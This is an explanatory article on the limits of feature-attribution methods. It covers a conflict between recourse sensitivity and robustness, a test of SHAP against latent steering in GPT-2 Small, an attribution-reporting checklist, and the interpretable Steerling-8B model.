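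An attribution can be read as a direction in which to change the input. It is recourse sensitive if moving a limited distance in that direction can bring about the outcome the user wants. Any direction that does so is acceptable, and if no change within that distance would work, the attribution can be anything. An attribution method is robust if the attribution is a continuous function of the input.

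The conflict arises even for f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving left by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 only if x is 0.75 or less. By symmetry, moving right works only if x is −0.75 or more.

| Starting point | Directions that work | A useful attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| x below −0.75 | left | negative |
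| x between −0.75 and 0.75 | left or right | positive or negative, but not zero |
| x above 0.75 | right | positive |

A continuous attribution that starts negative and ends positive has to pass through zero. It can only do this in the middle region, where the user has two good options and a score of zero would indicate neither. So no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for this function. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for each goal they consider, such as reaching a preferred class, some continuous model has the same problem.

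For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is robust but zero at x = 0. Integrated gradients can give the wrong direction. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the score is negative for every x other than 0. A user at x = 3 who wants to lower the output and can move by at most 2 has to move right, but would move left if they took the sign of the score as the direction.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested an automatic check of profile pictures that requires enough contrast between a person and the background. For one rejected picture, darkening the background would have helped. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and the gradient methods gave every pixel zero. LIME gave all the pixels zero or all of them the same large positive score, depending on how it divided the picture. Changing the pixels according to any of these scores would have left the contrast unchanged.

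Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary idea, returning several attributions at once. For x², the explanation would be "left" below −0.75, "left or right" in the middle and "right" above 0.75. The list still changes at each boundary, but at least one option remains valid on both sides. This approach would require a definition of robustness for sets of explanations.

The conflict also disappears for some models. If the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, every input has a single nearest successful input. The change needed to reach it is both useful and continuous. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but most complex models probably don't. When the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues recommend prioritizing recourse, which seems right because stable advice that doesn't work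 is of little use to an applicant.

### A test inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing a language model's internal state. Their October experiment used short film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state using a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. It provided 32,768 latents from one of the model's middle layers.

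They trained a probe, a separate classifier, to predict a review's sentiment from these latents, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then selected 116 latents that were active in at least 5% of the reviews and had nonzero weights in a linear probe. To steer the model, they increased one latent at a time and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these changes:

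| Probe | Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The SHAP scores had a weak but statistically significant relationship with the size of the effect, but none of their correlations with its direction was significant. The linear probe's weights indicated direction much better, although they require no attribution method.

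For the linear probe, part of the explanation is probably how the scores were averaged over reviews. Each score is the weight times the difference between a latent's activation and its average in the background data. If the test reviews resemble the background data, these differences nearly cancel when averaged, and the sign of the result is mostly due to chance. A latent with a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.50 in the background and 0.48 in the test reviews would get −0.04, even though a higher activation raises the probe's output.

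The scores for individual reviews support this explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off latents that were active in a review, instead of increasing them. The direction of the effect had a correlation of 0.144 with that review's own scores and −0.311 with the averaged scores. Averaging therefore removes some information about direction, but a correlation of 0.144 is still too low to rely on.

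A more basic mismatch is that SHAP explained the probe, while steering changed the language model. A latent can help a probe recognise a positive review even if the model makes little use of it when choosing the next word. For the linear probe, the SHAP scores were exact for the chosen background, so their poor agreement with steering is evidence against using explanations of a probe to predict what the language model will do, not evidence that the SHAP scores were miscalculated.

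For the neural-network probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with steering. Correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. These methods share assumptions and explain the same probe, so their agreement does not independently confirm the attributions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create changes with a known cause. When they added a positive or negative clause, the attributions identified the latents that had changed with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520, probably because the deletion switches off the relevant latents, which then receive little attribution in the edited sentence. To find those latents, we would need to compare the edited sentence with the original instead of with an average background.

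The results come from one small model and one task. The measure of the effect was also imperfect, since the preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. Repeating the test on a newer model, with attributions for the model's own output, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the probe.

### Reporting the choices or changing the model

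One response to these problems is to report what a score measures. The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It is built around five choices:

- **Value function:** what the model receives when a feature is absent.
- **Reference:** the baseline.
- **Path:** the route from the reference to the input, for methods that add up slopes.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as close to the original, for methods such as LIME.
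- **Conservation rule:** what quantity a backward method passes through the layers.

In the running example, "x1 contributed 0.375" is ambiguous. Readers can check and reproduce the claim when it is written as "The Shapley value of x1 is 0.375, relative to the average output, with absent inputs drawn as fair coin flips." This wording also distinguishes the Shapley value from the effect of switching x1 off, which is 1.

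However, the checklist can't supply information that the score doesn't contain. We may know that the score in the three-model example compares x = 1 with a baseline of 0, but we still don't know what happens at 1.1. The impossibility theorem shows that its two requirements, completeness and linearity, aren't enough to answer questions about local changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both, so Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

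Another response is to train the model so that its attributions match the effects of interventions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They require an attribution to have both agreement, which means that it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance, and validity, which means that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention.

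In Steerling-8B, the attribution of an input token is the change in the output score when a mask replaces the token. This measurement is valid because the model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with missing tokens are familiar to it. An ordinary next-token model may never have been trained on such masks, so its change in score could be an artefact of the unfamiliar input.

For internal concepts, they add a layer just before the output that writes each token's score as a sum:

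score of a token = Σ contributions of the concepts + remainder.

If a concept contributes 0.8 to a token's score, removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 0.8. The attribution is exact for this intervention because the layer is additive. To give the concepts human-readable names, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens.

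The constraints reduced performance modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller experiments, the reduction didn't grow with scale. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters.

The guarantee covers only the interventions that the developers specified. Masking tokens one at a time misses interactions between them. The sum of two single-removal scores can be twice the fall that occurs when we remove both, as with x1 and x2 in the running example. A model could therefore satisfy agreement for single removals but not for pairs.

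The concept scores are also exact only for changes to the concept layer. They don't explain how the earlier layers detected a concept, and the remainder has no human-readable name. A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sports.

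The checklist is more practical for a model already in use because it doesn't require retraining. A lender could report its baseline and value function, then query the model about changes an applicant could actually make. Developers building a new model could instead train it for faithful attributions if they know in advance which interventions its users will care about.
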